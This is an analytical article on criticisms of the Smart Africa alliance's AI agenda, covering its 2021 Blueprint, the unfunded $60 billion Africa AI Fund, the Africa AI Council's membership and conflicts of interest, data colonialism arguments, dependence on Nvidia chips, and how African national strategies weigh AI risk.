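# Criticisms of Smart Africa and its AI agenda

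## What Smart Africa has promised on AI and what it has delivered

Smart Africa is an alliance of African governments that promotes digital development, with technology companies, development agencies and international bodies as partners. Its secretariat is in Kigali, Rwanda. In 2021 it published "Artificial Intelligence for Africa", known as the Blueprint, which is a guide to writing national AI strategies. In November 2025 its board set up the Africa AI Council, a 15-member advisory body. Critics of this agenda mainly complain that delivery is slow, that the work depends on donors and foreign firms, that the risks of AI get little attention, and that people get weak protection against their own governments. Many of these critics write about African AI policy in general and never mention Smart Africa, so their complaints may not apply to the alliance. Slow delivery is the easiest complaint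 to check, because the promises are written down and most are several years old.

### The alliance and the African Union

In October 2013 the leaders of seven countries (Rwanda, Kenya, Uganda, South Sudan, Mali, Gabon and Burkina Faso) adopted the Smart Africa Manifesto at a summit in Kigali. Membership grew from 37 states to 42 in the three years to November 2025, according to GhanaWeb's *Africa accelerates plans for a single digital market by 2030* (2025). Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, chairs the board. *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a press release from the alliance on allAfrica, lists the other board members as the heads of the member states, the African Union's commissioner for energy and infrastructure, the secretary-general of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications), and representatives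 of companies and development partners. Lacina Koné has run the secretariat as director general since 2019.

The African Union has endorsed Smart Africa, as the alliance noted in a statement reported in allAfrica's *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to Speak At Pan African Ai Summit* (2026), but the two are separate organisations. The Union is based on a treaty, and its assembly can adopt conventions that bind the countries that ratify them. Smart Africa has no such power. It advises governments, brings them together, runs projects and gives companies a place on its board. The Union also adopted its own Continental AI Strategy (the AU Strategy) in July 2024, three years after Smart Africa's Blueprint.

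### What the Blueprint proposed

Sedola, Pescino and Greene, three consultants paid with German support, wrote *Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint* (2021). It advises each government to act in five areas, which it calls pillars. Human capital covers AI courses in schools and universities, retraining for workers, and forecasts of the skills employers will need. "From lab to market" covers support for research and trials, so that a pilot can become a product or a public service. Networking covers partnerships between the state and companies, and campaigns to attract foreign talent and firms. Infrastructure covers telecommunications and data collection. The last pillar, regulation, covers ethical guidelines, law reform and international standards.

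That is advice for individual countries. Chapter 6 adds a roadmap for the continent, with three parts:

- **Joint policies.** Governments would compare their AI policies and learn from one another. Smart Africa had already set up a working group for the purpose.
- **Shared data.** A series of conferences and workshops would end in a document recommending how to treat data fit for training AI as a public asset, and what technical standards it should meet.
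- **A federated cloud.** Each country would keep its own data centres, and common software would let researchers, companies and public bodies anywhere on the continent draw on them. An inventory of existing computing capacity would come first.

Neither this roadmap nor the recommendations in chapter 7 come with a deadline, a budget or a measurable target. The number of data workshops is to be "pre-defined" but is not given. The closest thing to an indicator is a suggestion that countries could judge the quality of their research by how often other researchers cite it, without a target level.

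The Blueprint's lack of dates and budgets is defensible for the five pillars, because it is a guide and those details belong in national plans. It is less defensible for the roadmap, because no single country could build a pan-African cloud and a continental body would have to set the dates and funding. The African Union cannot force its members to fund an AI plan either, but its own plan does have a set period, 2025 to 2030, according to the OECD's online policy navigator entry *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). In a foreword to the Blueprint, Koné called it only a beginning and asked for "concrete projects", which suggests that he saw the difficulty.

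### Three kinds of gap

Policy writers use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between what a policy commits to and what somebody has funded, built or enacted. The term covers three different failures, which are worth separating because their remedies have little in common.

A promise may fail because it is never funded, because the funded project is never built, or because too few people use what is built. News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) alleges that the past decade's digital identity and e-government schemes lost billions of dollars to opaque contracts and stalled projects, though it names none of them and does not accuse Smart Africa. Koné has given an example of low use. Only 46% of Africans use the internet, he told African Business in *Data is the new oil* (2025), but that does not mean networks cover only 46% of them.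 Building more masts would do little for people who already have coverage but stay offline.

### The shared cloud and the common data space

Five years after the Blueprint, there is little evidence of the federated cloud. The website for Smart Africa's 2025 conference, the Transform Africa Summit, listed cloud computing and data centres as a topic for "solutions-oriented conversations". GhanaWeb's report on the conference, held in Conakry, Guinea, named three flagship projects, none of them a shared cloud: SANIA, a platform that introduces start-ups to investors; SADX, a data exchange; and digital identity.

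Meanwhile, governments had repeated the promise. In April 2025, ministers and officials at a summit in Kigali signed the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by AI Expo Africa. It commits them to "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" in every region (compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs) and to regional data centres joined by a fast network. Like the 2021 roadmap, it has no dates. Later that year, in a session recorded as the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025), a Smart Africa speaker began with computing power when explaining the purpose of the Africa AI Council. No budget, contract or site for the shared cloud has come to light, so the project looks like a failure of the first kind, a promise without money.

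The data space is a more mixed case, because Smart Africa has produced something with a similar name. SADX, as Biometric Update described it, is an exchange for cross-border identity checks in Benin, Ghana and Rwanda. Each check confirms a fact about one person. Sedola and colleagues had in mind bulk data for training AI systems, such as crop records or recorded speech from many countries in a common format. SADX may prove very useful, and it is evidence that the alliance does more than hold conferences, but it isn't the AI data space. GhanaWeb's report had no figures for how many people or agencies use it. On open data for AI, the Declaration again promises a framework, as the Blueprint had.

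### The $60 billion fund

The Declaration also contains the largest promise, a $60 billion Africa AI Fund to pay for infrastructure, companies, training and research. Its signatories, 52 countries plus the African Union and Smart Africa, wrote that the fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic capital. One of the summit's organisers described the plan more cautiously and more accurately in The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, listing "ambitions to raise" the money among the declaration's aims.

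In January 2026 News Ghana found the fund "largely on paper", with no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable for raising capital. The article wrongly counts the Democratic Republic of Congo as a signatory, and it has the Africa AI Council overseeing the fund, a role the Declaration does not mention. But it is right about the formula and timetable, neither of which is in the Declaration. A Senegalese official had warned in May 2025 that nothing concrete would happen before the next African Union summit. A Moroccan representative took comfort that someone had at least costed the fund. As of December 2026, no public record has surfaced of a government, bank or foundation committing a sum to it.

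Split evenly among the 52 countries, the $60 billion fund would come to about $1.15 billion each. Kenya has promised roughly $1.1 billion for AI up to 2030, which *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) ranks among the largest AI budgets in Africa. The paper also singles out Ethiopia for its funding, which is about $7.7 million a year for the national AI institute. Most of the fund would therefore have to come from private and philanthropic sources, and nobody has said publicly who they would be.

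The Africa AI Fund is easy to confuse with two separate efforts, both covered by iAfrica. The East African Community has committed its members to a regional AI fund, and the African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme have launched a $10 billion AI initiative. Smart Africa is not solely to blame for the Africa AI Fund's slow start, since it was one of 54 signatories. But Sedola and colleagues had recommended joint regional investment funds for AI in 2021, so the alliance had four years to consider how one might work before it signed.

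### The model AI policy

In July 2025 Smart Africa worked with African officials in Geneva on a harmonised AI policy, a template that countries could adapt so that their rules would fit together. *What's Next for Africa's AI Future?* (2025), written two months later by staff of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute that took part, said the launch was expected in Conakry that November. GhanaWeb's summary of the Conakry agreements mentions digital skills, payments, data exchange and internet governance, but no AI template, and no report of a launch has turned up since. Drafts may be circulating among ministries. Lack of money cannot explain the apparent delay, because the template costs very little compared with a cloud or a fund. A public version would be the simplest thing for the alliance to show its critics.

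Other groups have gone ahead in the meantime. In July 2026, six French-speaking West African countries adopted a shared framework for governing AI, under an initiative led by the advocacy organisation Niyel (Whitehead, 2026, *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*). By November, a draft AI strategy for the East African Community was before ministers (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*). Governments evidently want common rules, and some are developing them in smaller groups.

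### The Africa AI Council

The Council exists, but it was slow to form. In February 2025 Smart Africa announced that it had already established the Council and would unveil the 15 members at the Kigali summit in April (Benamara (2025), in *Smart Africa Forms AI Council to Shape Africa’s AI Future*). In April the Council gained more endorsements, but Smart Africa did not name the members. The alliance's Steering Committee, which the African Union and the ITU co-chair, backed the Council's creation, according to CIPESA (2025), a digital policy group based in Uganda. The signatories of the Declaration also backed it. TechArena (2025) reported that Smart Africa had also promised to have the Council's operational roadmap ready for the Transform Africa Summit later in the year.

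Smart Africa then opened a public call for nominations, which closed on 12 September, five months after the alliance had planned to present the chosen candidates (iAfrica, 2025). In November it named the board's members, choosing seven ministers and eight people from companies, research, philanthropy and the media from more than 400 applicants. A seven-month delay to run an open competition is not a serious failing, and the result is arguably better for it. The November press release on allAfrica lists the members and their mandate to give "strategic, actionable recommendations" on AI, but it does not include the operational roadmap.

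The Council first met in person in Barcelona around the start of March 2026, alongside a telecoms trade fair. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) relays an official's account of progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but names no decision or document. The Council has six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. On 1 December 2026 Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance, a non-profit, launched an AI Leaders Collective to help them. According to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026), a working group will pose one question at a time, and officials, researchers and business people from Africa and elsewhere will spend a short "sprint" comparing what has worked and what has failed. The announcement gave no dates for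 the first sprints and no method for choosing participants.

The Council does not appear to have published any recommendation, report or work plan in the year since its members took their seats. This is weak evidence that it is failing to deliver, because government advisers often work in private and a year is not long for a body of busy ministers and executives. But the Council exists to make recommendations, and outsiders cannot judge recommendations they have not seen.

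Some critics have wrongly described the Council as not yet established. News Ghana still called it "proposed" in January 2026, two months after the board had named its members, and AI Frontier Africa's newsletter *The Turning Point* (2026) repeated the mistake that spring. Smart Africa is partly responsible for the confusion because it announced the Council as established in February 2025 and again that November. Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, in Kenya's *Standard*, describes the Africa Public Interest AI Council, a separate body that has existed since October 2026 and is unrelated to Smart Africa's Council.

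### What the alliance can say in reply

Smart Africa can advise its member states, but it cannot pass laws, raise taxes or make them pay for a shared cloud. Koné also disputes that the organisation has little to show. Closing the Conakry summit, he spoke of "new platforms launched, stronger partnerships, and tangible results", according to the SAMENA Council, a telecoms industry body.

The point about powers is fair for the cloud and the fund, but it doesn't apply to the policy template or the Council's recommendations, which need only people to write them and a decision to publish. It is also hard to reconcile with how the alliance's admirers now describe it. GhanaWeb's article describes Smart Africa as growing from a consultative platform into an institution that carries out "large-scale digital projects across the continent", and such an institution should expect questions about which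 projects it has finished.

A better reply points to the member states. The Blueprint was above all a guide to writing national AI strategies, and national AI strategies have multiplied. The table in the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, current to April 2026, has 17 countries with one. Only Mauritius (2018) and Egypt (2020) came before the Blueprint. Two countries followed in 2022, three in 2023, four in 2024 and five in 2025, and Zimbabwe adopted its strategy in 2026. (The table also has Zimbabwe under 2023, which must be a slip: Onunwa and Shehu found it still drafting in October 2025.)

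Many of these strategies share the Blueprint's weakness. Onunwa and Shehu scored twenty countries on twelve criteria and found that more than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or ways to monitor progress. They criticize national governments, not Smart Africa. At the OECD's workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, officials described similar problems from their own experience, including unclear mandates, pilот projects that outlast their funding, and falling foreign aid.

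It is hard to say how much of the growth the Blueprint caused, but people who work on African AI policy do know it. The Declaration cites it in its preamble, and the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit, counts it among the frameworks that have guided policy on the continent. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) credits Olivier Gakwaya of Smart Africa, who had been one of the Blueprint's editors. This is evidence that the Blueprint influenced other continental documents, but weaker evidence of its effect inside ministries.

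Governments all over the world were writing AI strategies in the same years, more of them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and African governments had help from UNESCO and other agencies, so the dates do not show whether the Blueprint prompted any national strategy. Finding its five pillars in a strategy would also be weak evidence, because the European Commission's AI Watch project had used the same five headings to sort European strategies in 2020, and a ministry could have taken them from there. The countries closest to the Blueprint are a better test. South Africa championed the project, and Rwanda and Uganda contributed to it, so if the guide had been decisive, those three should have been among the first to finish. Rwanda adopted its strategy in 2022, but in April 2026 the OECD still listed South Africa and Uganda as working on theirs.

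## Dependence on donors, foreign firms and foreign computing power

German aid helped produce the Blueprint, and money from an American foundation helped start the Africa AI Council. Critics of African AI policy often treat facts like these as evidence that outsiders pay for the agenda, shape its content and profit from it.

Any of these could be true without the others. Credits and grant records can show who pays. Influence is harder to prove. A critic would need to find a passage that a funder requested or had removed, or at least a recommendation that suits the funder and has no better explanation. Finding out who profits requires tracing the money from African users and African data to the companies' owners.

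### Who pays

Sedola and colleagues worked for GFA Consulting, a German firm. Their credits page includes thanks to Germany's development ministry (BMZ) and GIZ, the German government's development agency. Two of the eight editors came from GIZ and two from Smart Africa. The other four were a South African official and three academics from the University of Johannesburg. Contributors included Intel, Microsoft, the World Bank, the African Union and the ITU.

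Benamara reported in February 2025 that Qhala, a Kenyan consultancy, had raised start-up funding from the Gates Foundation to help Smart Africa write the Council's strategic plan. The announcement did not include the amount. Qhala was also preparing an AI governance toolkit, an index of AI talent and a framework for a pan-African research centre. The alliance expected the Council to use all three.

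A smaller example is the Africa Data Leadership Initiative, a network for data-policy officials that Smart Africa runs with the Digital Impact Alliance and the UN Economic Commission for Africa. The Hewlett Foundation, an American funder, renewed its support for the network for one year, according to its grant record *United Nations Foundation* (2023). Africapreneurs reports that the new AI Leaders Collective grew out of the same collaboration.

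Outsiders have paid for much of the thinking behind the agenda, but that does not make the whole alliance dependent on them. Showing dependence would require comparing these grants with what the 42 member states and the corporate members pay in.

Relying on donors also carries the risk that they stay away. Chinasa Okolo, who writes on AI policy in Africa as a researcher, attended the April 2025 summit in Kigali and noticed that prominent funders were missing, especially European and North American development agencies. Okolo's *AI is not Africa’s savior* (2025) linked their absence to Rwanda's conflict with the Democratic Republic of Congo. This is one participant's observation, and it does not cover private foundations. CIPESA's *Why It’s Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* recorded that the Gates Foundation signed an agreement at the summit to put $7.5 million into an AI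 hub in Rwanda.

Rwanda's government hosted the summit, so the boycott, if it was one, was not aimed at Smart Africa. But the alliance is so closely tied to Rwanda that a quarrel with the country could easily drive partners away. The governments signed the Africa Declaration without the agencies present, but paying for it will be harder because the Africa AI Fund still has no known backers.

### Who shapes the content

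The second worry, usually called corporate capture, is that a company gains so much influence over public rules that the rules serve the company. Okolo (2026) extends the idea to foundations and aid agencies in *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa’s AI Moment*, an essay for the Pan African Review. She points out that Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the drafting of Nigeria's AI strategy, and that GIZ and the European Union support work on AI and data rules across the continent. She does not mention Smart Africa, but GIZ and Microsoft both appear in the Blueprint's credits.

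Okolo's best evidence comes from Brazil. In 2025, she writes, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google lobbied against part of the country's AI bill, and the government then removed content recommendation algorithms from the list of high-risk systems. The companies, their demand and the changed text are all on record in that case, but nobody has produced similar evidence for the Blueprint.

Some of the Blueprint's recommendations favour its own contributors. It advises governments to engage with donors such as the World Bank, the European Commission and GIZ, two of which had helped to produce it. It repeatedly recommends standards from the IEEE, an engineers' association that contributed, and it suggests a Microsoft programme as a source of grants. Contributors seem to have each sent in a paragraph about their own programmes, which is self-interested but fairly harmless.

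The advice on regulation matters more. Sedola and colleagues tell governments to pass binding rules only where the market and voluntary codes cannot deal with a problem, which most technology companies would welcome. But many governments that had no help from Microsoft held the same view in 2021. Sedola and colleagues also wrote, "Local AI avoids dependencies from international platform monopolies," a claim no large platform would have asked them to make. On this evidence, the outsiders had access to the drafting and perhaps some influence over it, but they did not control it.

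The Council gives critics more to work with. allAfrica carried the list of its eight "independent" members:

| Member | Position | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Paulin Basinga | Director for Africa, Gates Foundation | American foundation |
| Karim Beguir | Founder and chief executive, InstaDeep | AI company founded in Tunisia |
| Yasser Shaker | Chief executive, Orange Middle East and Africa | Arm of a French telecoms group |
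| Chenai Chair | Director, Masakhane African Languages Hub | African-language AI project |
| Akua Gyekye | Head of government affairs for Africa, Microsoft | American technology company |
| Vukosi Marivate | Chair of data science, University of Pretoria; co-founder, Lelapa AI | South African university; AI start-up |
| Walid Naffati | Chief executive and editor-in-chief, Tunisie Haut Débit | Tunisian technology news outlet |
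| Alex Okosi | Managing director for Sub-Saharan Africa, Google | American technology company |

"Independent" here can only mean independent of governments. Four of the eight work for a foreign company or foundation, and a fifth is from InstaDeep, which the German drug maker BioNTech bought in 2023. Chair and Marivate work on AI for African languages, a field that also relies on donors. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, funders pledged $10 million to this field, with technical support from GIZ, according to Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*.

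Gyekye's job is to deal with governments on Microsoft's behalf, and the Council now gives her a formal role in advising them. Basinga's foundation paid for work on the strategic plan of a body he sits on. Okosi's position is also awkward, though less visibly. One of the Council's six working groups covers infrastructure, and his employer, Google, owns shares in Cassava Technologies, which is building the best-known AI data centres in Africa.

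None of this is improper in itself. An AI council with nobody from the industry would know less, and the members were chosen through an open competition that Smart Africa ran with the African Union and the ITU. But the November press release includes no rules on conflicts of interest. Okolo's essay proposes that governments make technology companies disclose their lobbying and any funding they give to officials or advisory bodies, a remedy that would suit the Council well. A public register of members' interests would cost almost nothing.

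### The data colonialism argument

The claim about profits has the most theory behind it. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias set out the thesis of "data colonialism", which holds that taking data from people for others' profit continues the extraction of colonial rule. They argue that platforms now treat everyday life as theirs for the taking, as colonial powers treated land, minerals and labour. They dislike comparisons with oil, because oil is already in the ground, while data exists only after somebody has built a system to record people. *African Business* used the oil comparison as the headline for its interview with Koné of Smart Africa.

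Michael Kwet's *Digital Colonialism* (2019) compares the software, hardware and networks owned by American firms with the railways that colonial governments built to carry raw materials to the coast. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that imported systems carry the assumptions of the societies that built them and leave little room for local products. She also criticises Africans in technology and government who talk about their own people as a resource to mine.

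Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. People's daily activity yields data with commercial value.
2. Companies collect it on terms that people did not negotiate, and pay them little or nothing.
3. Turning data into AI products takes computing power and engineers, and foreign firms control most of both.
4. Those firms sell the products back to Africans, keep the profit and weaken local competitors.
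5. The arrangement therefore continues colonial extraction.

The first four steps are claims about markets that evidence can support or refute. The fifth is a historical comparison, and a reader who finds it absurd may still have to accept the economic complaint.

In *Africa Is Not Ready for the AI Era*, the investor Meka compares data to minerals that Africa exported raw and bought back refined, and fears that much of AI's projected value will leave the continent in licence fees and cloud bills. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, use the phrase "technological colonialism" to describe the situation of countries that have to rely on systems built from Western data for Western conditions. Neither text is about Smart Africa, which shares some of these concerns. A speaker at the Internet Governance Forum justified the Council partly by arguing that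 Africans themselves should train AI on their languages, because systems trained by others would bring cultural bias.

Scholars object to the colonial comparison because colonial rule meant conquest, forced labour and mass killing, and accepting an app's terms of service involves none of these. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang had already warned in *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012) that such language loses its meaning when used loosely, since for them decolonisation means giving back land. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing colonialism's function, which was to extract, and not its violence.

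Their thesis also covers internet users in Europe and America, which makes it less useful for explaining what is specific to Africa. Focusing on foreign extractors can also distract from the African governments and companies that collect data on Africans. That last objection may be the most relevant to Smart Africa, since it is an alliance of governments.

A simpler flaw in the comparison with minerals is that a dataset remains available after a foreign company copies it, unlike copper ore exported from Zambia. Whether Africans lose anything depends on whether they have the computing power to use the data too.

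### Who gains from open data

Sedola and colleagues expect that if governments treat data as a public asset and share it, businesses will build on it, compete and improve public services. One of their examples is Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan start-up that collects recordings of spoken Kinyarwanda and publishes them on a platform run by the American non-profit Mozilla. The start-up uses voice data to develop software that reads government announcements aloud to people who cannot read them. According to Devex, GIZ worked with Mozilla on open voice data for Kinyarwanda and two other languages. The Blueprint was therefore recommending an approach that its German partner already supported.

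Anyone can download the recordings. A student in Kigali can use them to train a modest model, but a large American company can use them to improve a product it sells worldwide. Rwandans may still be better off, because a farmer who gets good advice by telephone in her own language benefits no matter who built the system. But the profit will tend to go to whoever has the computers, engineers and customers.

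The Blueprint anticipated part of this problem. Its roadmap paired shared data with the federated cloud, which would have given African researchers somewhere to process what their governments released. Opening the data without the cloud would carry out only the half of the plan that helps foreign firms most. That harm is still mostly hypothetical, because the continental data space does not exist yet either.

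Some African researchers want to change the licences. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, from the University of Pretoria, sets easier terms for users in Africa and other developing countries and calls for users in rich countries to share benefits with the communities that supplied the data. Lelapa AI, a start-up co-founded by Council member Marivate, published the Esethu licence in 2025 with a similar aim.

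Such licences have drawbacks. A dataset whose terms depend on where users live is not open in the usual sense, and some researchers and companies will avoid it. Enforcement is difficult, because a model's owner can keep its training data secret and a small language community would struggle to sue a large company abroad. The licences also do not affect text and speech that companies have already gathered from the web. They suit new, carefully made collections such as recorded speech, which the Blueprint hoped to see more of.

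### Who owns the machines

Africa has about 18% of the world's people, but CIPESA put its share of data-centre capacity at under 1% in 2025, and Meka puts it at less than 2%. *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of less than 1% for data centres built for AI.

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for Africa's share of AI chips. Speakers at a recent G20 event celebrated a rise from 80 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) to 2,000. Meka was unimpressed, noting that Meta had deployed about 350,000 of one advanced type in 2024 and that India's national programme had reached 38,000.

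In 2021 Sedola and colleagues wrote that AI applications had become "more affordable through cloud computing" and that developing countries could benefit as a result. Earlier in the document they acknowledged that data storage and processing could be expensive to build, buy or import. Both statements can be true, because renting a finished AI service by the month is cheap compared with building one, while training a model takes many chips running for a long time.

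A 2024 analysis for the UN Development Programme found that only about 5% of African AI researchers could get the computing power they needed, according to an article from the Social Science Research Council. About 1% had GPUs on site, 4% could pay for limited cloud access, and the other 95% relied on shared or free tools such as Google Colab. Most of these researchers could afford cloud computing only because Google provided some of it for free, which it could stop doing.

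Cassava, a company founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, has made the most serious attempt to change this. It is not a Smart Africa project. In March 2025 it announced an "AI factory" in Cape Town, to open that June, with Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria to follow. ITWeb reported that work was still at an early stage in March 2026, but Bloomberg reported that the site was running at full capacity by November. *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a second site, which rents GPUs to government bodies and businesses.

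The plan is for 12,000 GPUs across the five countries, at a cost of $720 million, according to *Masiyiwa’s Cassava taps Silicon Valley’s Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026), a New Zimbabwe news report. That would be six times the number the G20 speakers applauded but less than a third of India's. Masiyiwa told IT-Online that most African universities already had access to Cassava's computing power and that about two dozen start-ups had come forward with real requirements. These figures come from the seller, but a full data centre suggests that demand exists.

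The new sites let Africans process data on African soil, under African law and with a supplier they can visit, but the sites still depend on foreign technology. All the chips come from Nvidia, an American company, and in October 2026 Cassava also began to host Nvidia's AI models. Nvidia and Google both own shares in Cassava, as ITWeb noted, so some of the profit will leave Africa even when the customer and the data centre are African. Cassava is seeking up to $1 billion more from investors in the United States and the Middle East, mostly to buy more Nvidia chips.

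Its competitors also rely on Nvidia. *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026) reported that a group of South African companies is installing more than 400 GPUs, all from Nvidia. Nvidia is also involved in a planned 500-megawatt site near Casablanca. Whitehead (2026) wrote about this dependence in *Nvidia Investigation Highlights How Much Africa’s AI Build-Out Depends on One Supplier*, after an investigation by Nvidia's own board caused its shares to fall sharply in November 2026. Most of the world buys from Nvidia too, but a buyer of 12,000 chips has much less bargaining power than a buyer of several hundred thousand.

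### The case for taking the money

Smart Africa's defenders can point out that seven government ministers sit on the Council beside the eight independents. Only five of the 15 members come from foreign-owned companies and foundations, so it is hard for companies to dictate the outcome. The ministers' presence is less reassuring about the influence of donors. The Gates Foundation is funding the hub in Rwanda and planned hubs in Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal, and all of these countries except Senegal have ministers on the Council. Ministers whose governments are receiving grants from the foundation may be less willing to criticize it.

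The Blueprint also calls for "African AI sovereignty" and for some independence in "crucial policy areas". It does not say which areas those are or how much independence would be enough, and elsewhere it urges governments to attract foreign companies and donors. These aims can coexist, but without a definition of sovereignty, a government could describe almost any deal as compatible with it.

The most persuasive reply is that refusing outside money may mean building nothing. Cassava's planned expansion would cost about $60,000 per chip, presumably including buildings and networks. At that rate, the $7.5 million for Rwanda's hub would buy roughly 125 chips. Few African governments could pay for a large AI data centre from taxes. Even Meka, who wants Africa to own its digital resources, accepts leasing foreign computing power under strict local rules while African infrastructure catches up.

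That reply is convincing for data centres but weak for policy documents. Writing a guide, planning a council and staffing six working groups cost little by comparison, and 42 governments could share the cost. A funder's influence also matters most in this work. If Smart Africa can't fund everything itself, it should pay for its own policy advice and use outside money for computing infrastructure.

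Governments can negotiate the terms that come with the machines. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, an American research group, Okolo warned of systems that are cheap for the first few years and unaffordable once a country relies on them, and of contract clauses that give companies access to sensitive data. Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia have already turned down US-linked agreements that would have moved their citizens' health data abroad. Smart Africa could help smaller members do the same by collecting contracts and publishing the clauses to avoid.

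## Whether the focus on development neglects AI risk

An AI system bought at a fair price can still give patients dangerous advice. Several researchers argue that African governments overlook such dangers because they present AI mainly as a means to economic growth and better services, and treat risk as secondary.

A government can put development ahead of AI risk without ignoring the risk, as long as it still names the dangers, assigns someone to deal with them and funds the work. Many governments fall between this and ignoring risk entirely, with a page on ethics in the national strategy but nobody assigned to act on it.

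### Regulation and ethics in the Blueprint

Chapter 4 of the Blueprint distinguishes hard law, which a state enforces, from soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and codes that it does not. Sedola and colleagues prefer soft law. Regulation, they write, "should not be promulgated unless a particular concern is noted" that neither the market nor soft law can address. They name three areas where hard law is probably the only option:

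- copyright and patents, which protect AI software;
- a legal regime that encourages investment and the sharing of technology, protects intellectual property and requires accountability;
- unfair competition law.

This list mostly protects businesses. Someone harmed by an AI system would have to rely on the word "accountability", and the chapter does not explain who would be accountable to whom. Sedola and colleagues preferred soft law partly because they expected few AI laws anywhere for some years. They also warned that too much regulation could stifle innovation and too little would leave citizens unprotected.

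The rest of the chapter gives risk more attention than the list does. It warns that biased training data can cause discrimination in housing, medical care and education, and cites a finding that only one of ten AI tools for breast imaging disclosed the demographics of its dataset. It endorses a United Nations panel's recommendations that humans remain accountable for AI decisions, that audits check compliance, and that machines never make life-and-death decisions. Chapter 6 also proposes independent councils to advise on ethics.

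In chapter 7, Sedola and colleagues tell countries without a data protection law to make one a priority. Such a law is hard law, but their own list of three omits it, so a minister who read only the list might pass a patent law before a data protection law.

The chapter does not discuss disinformation or the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. That omission was easier to excuse in 2021, before the public had chatbots that write fluent text. The chapter also recommends audits but does not specify who would carry them out. Overall, the Blueprint puts development ahead of risk but does not ignore risk.

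### How national governments treat risk

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examine what governments themselves have said and divide AI risks into two categories. Proximate safety covers near-term harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, biased decisions and cybercrime. Structural safety covers the longer-term dangers that AI could concentrate power in a few states or companies, weaken democracy and human oversight, or pursue goals at odds with human welfare. They present the division as a working tool and do not treat either category as more important.

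They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten states and the African Union, dating from 2023 to 2026. To these they added AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the Union. They read every document in full and rated it by hand. All thirteen countries' strategies rated high on development, but the safety ratings varied widely:

| Safety rating | Strategies and frameworks | Speeches and statements |
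|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union | Kenya, South Africa, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Nine countries have ratings for both their strategies and their speeches. Four rated lower for their speeches, four rated the same for both, and only South Africa rated higher for its speeches. Ethiopia and Nigeria had the largest drops from strategy to speech, at two levels each.

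When governments did discuss safety, they concentrated on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found structural risks nearly absent, and they conclude that existing policies seem to give these risks no attention. The conclusion is too strong, because they also report that Kenya's strategy treats data colonialism and the power of platforms as governance problems, and both are at least partly about concentrated power.

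The speeches are weak evidence for rating countries. There are only 35 documents from 11 sources, or about three each, so one cautious speech could change a result. Iluobe and Selvan also left out some material because of language barriers, and they report no check on whether other readers would have given the same ratings. The strategies are a better sample because they cover 11 of the 17 countries that the OECD lists as having adopted one. Seven of the 13 countries rated medium or higher, which fits the description of governments that rank risk second, but "neglect" is a reasonable word for the other six.

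Iluobe and Selvan did not rate Smart Africa. On their scale, the Blueprint would probably rate high on development and medium on safety, with little on structural risk. There is also little sign that working on it made governments careless. South Africa, which championed the project, has one of only two policies that Iluobe and Selvan found cautious in tone, and Rwanda's strategy rates medium-high on safety. Uganda, another contributor, rates low, but the sample included only its public statements.

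### Technosolutionism

Okolo traces the optimism to "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve society's problems. At the April 2025 summit in Kigali, she heard AI presented as a cure for everything from corruption to conflict. Her best evidence is a session report that described AI as "the Only Way to Transform Critical Sectors in Sub-Saharan Africa". Google, Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University sponsored the session, and companies that sell AI to governments have an obvious reason to promote that idea. But the report was not Smart Africa's, and Okolo was criticizing the mood of the summit.

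The claim in her August 2025 essay that AI was still far from general intelligence is out of date, because the technology has advanced a great deal since. But her main point does not depend on AI being weak. Even the most capable model is no use to a clinic without electricity, and a more capable model can also do more damage.

Smart Africa's own position is milder. Sedola and colleagues tell governments to begin by asking "what the problems are and how it can be solved with AI". Asking about the problems is a good start, but the rest of the question assumes that AI is the solution, when a ministry might find that it needs more nurses and no AI. A member of the UN's AI panel gave better advice in September 2026, saying that countries should identify their communities' problems before deciding what data, infrastructure and technology to acquire (Whitehead, 2026, *UN AI Panel Member*).

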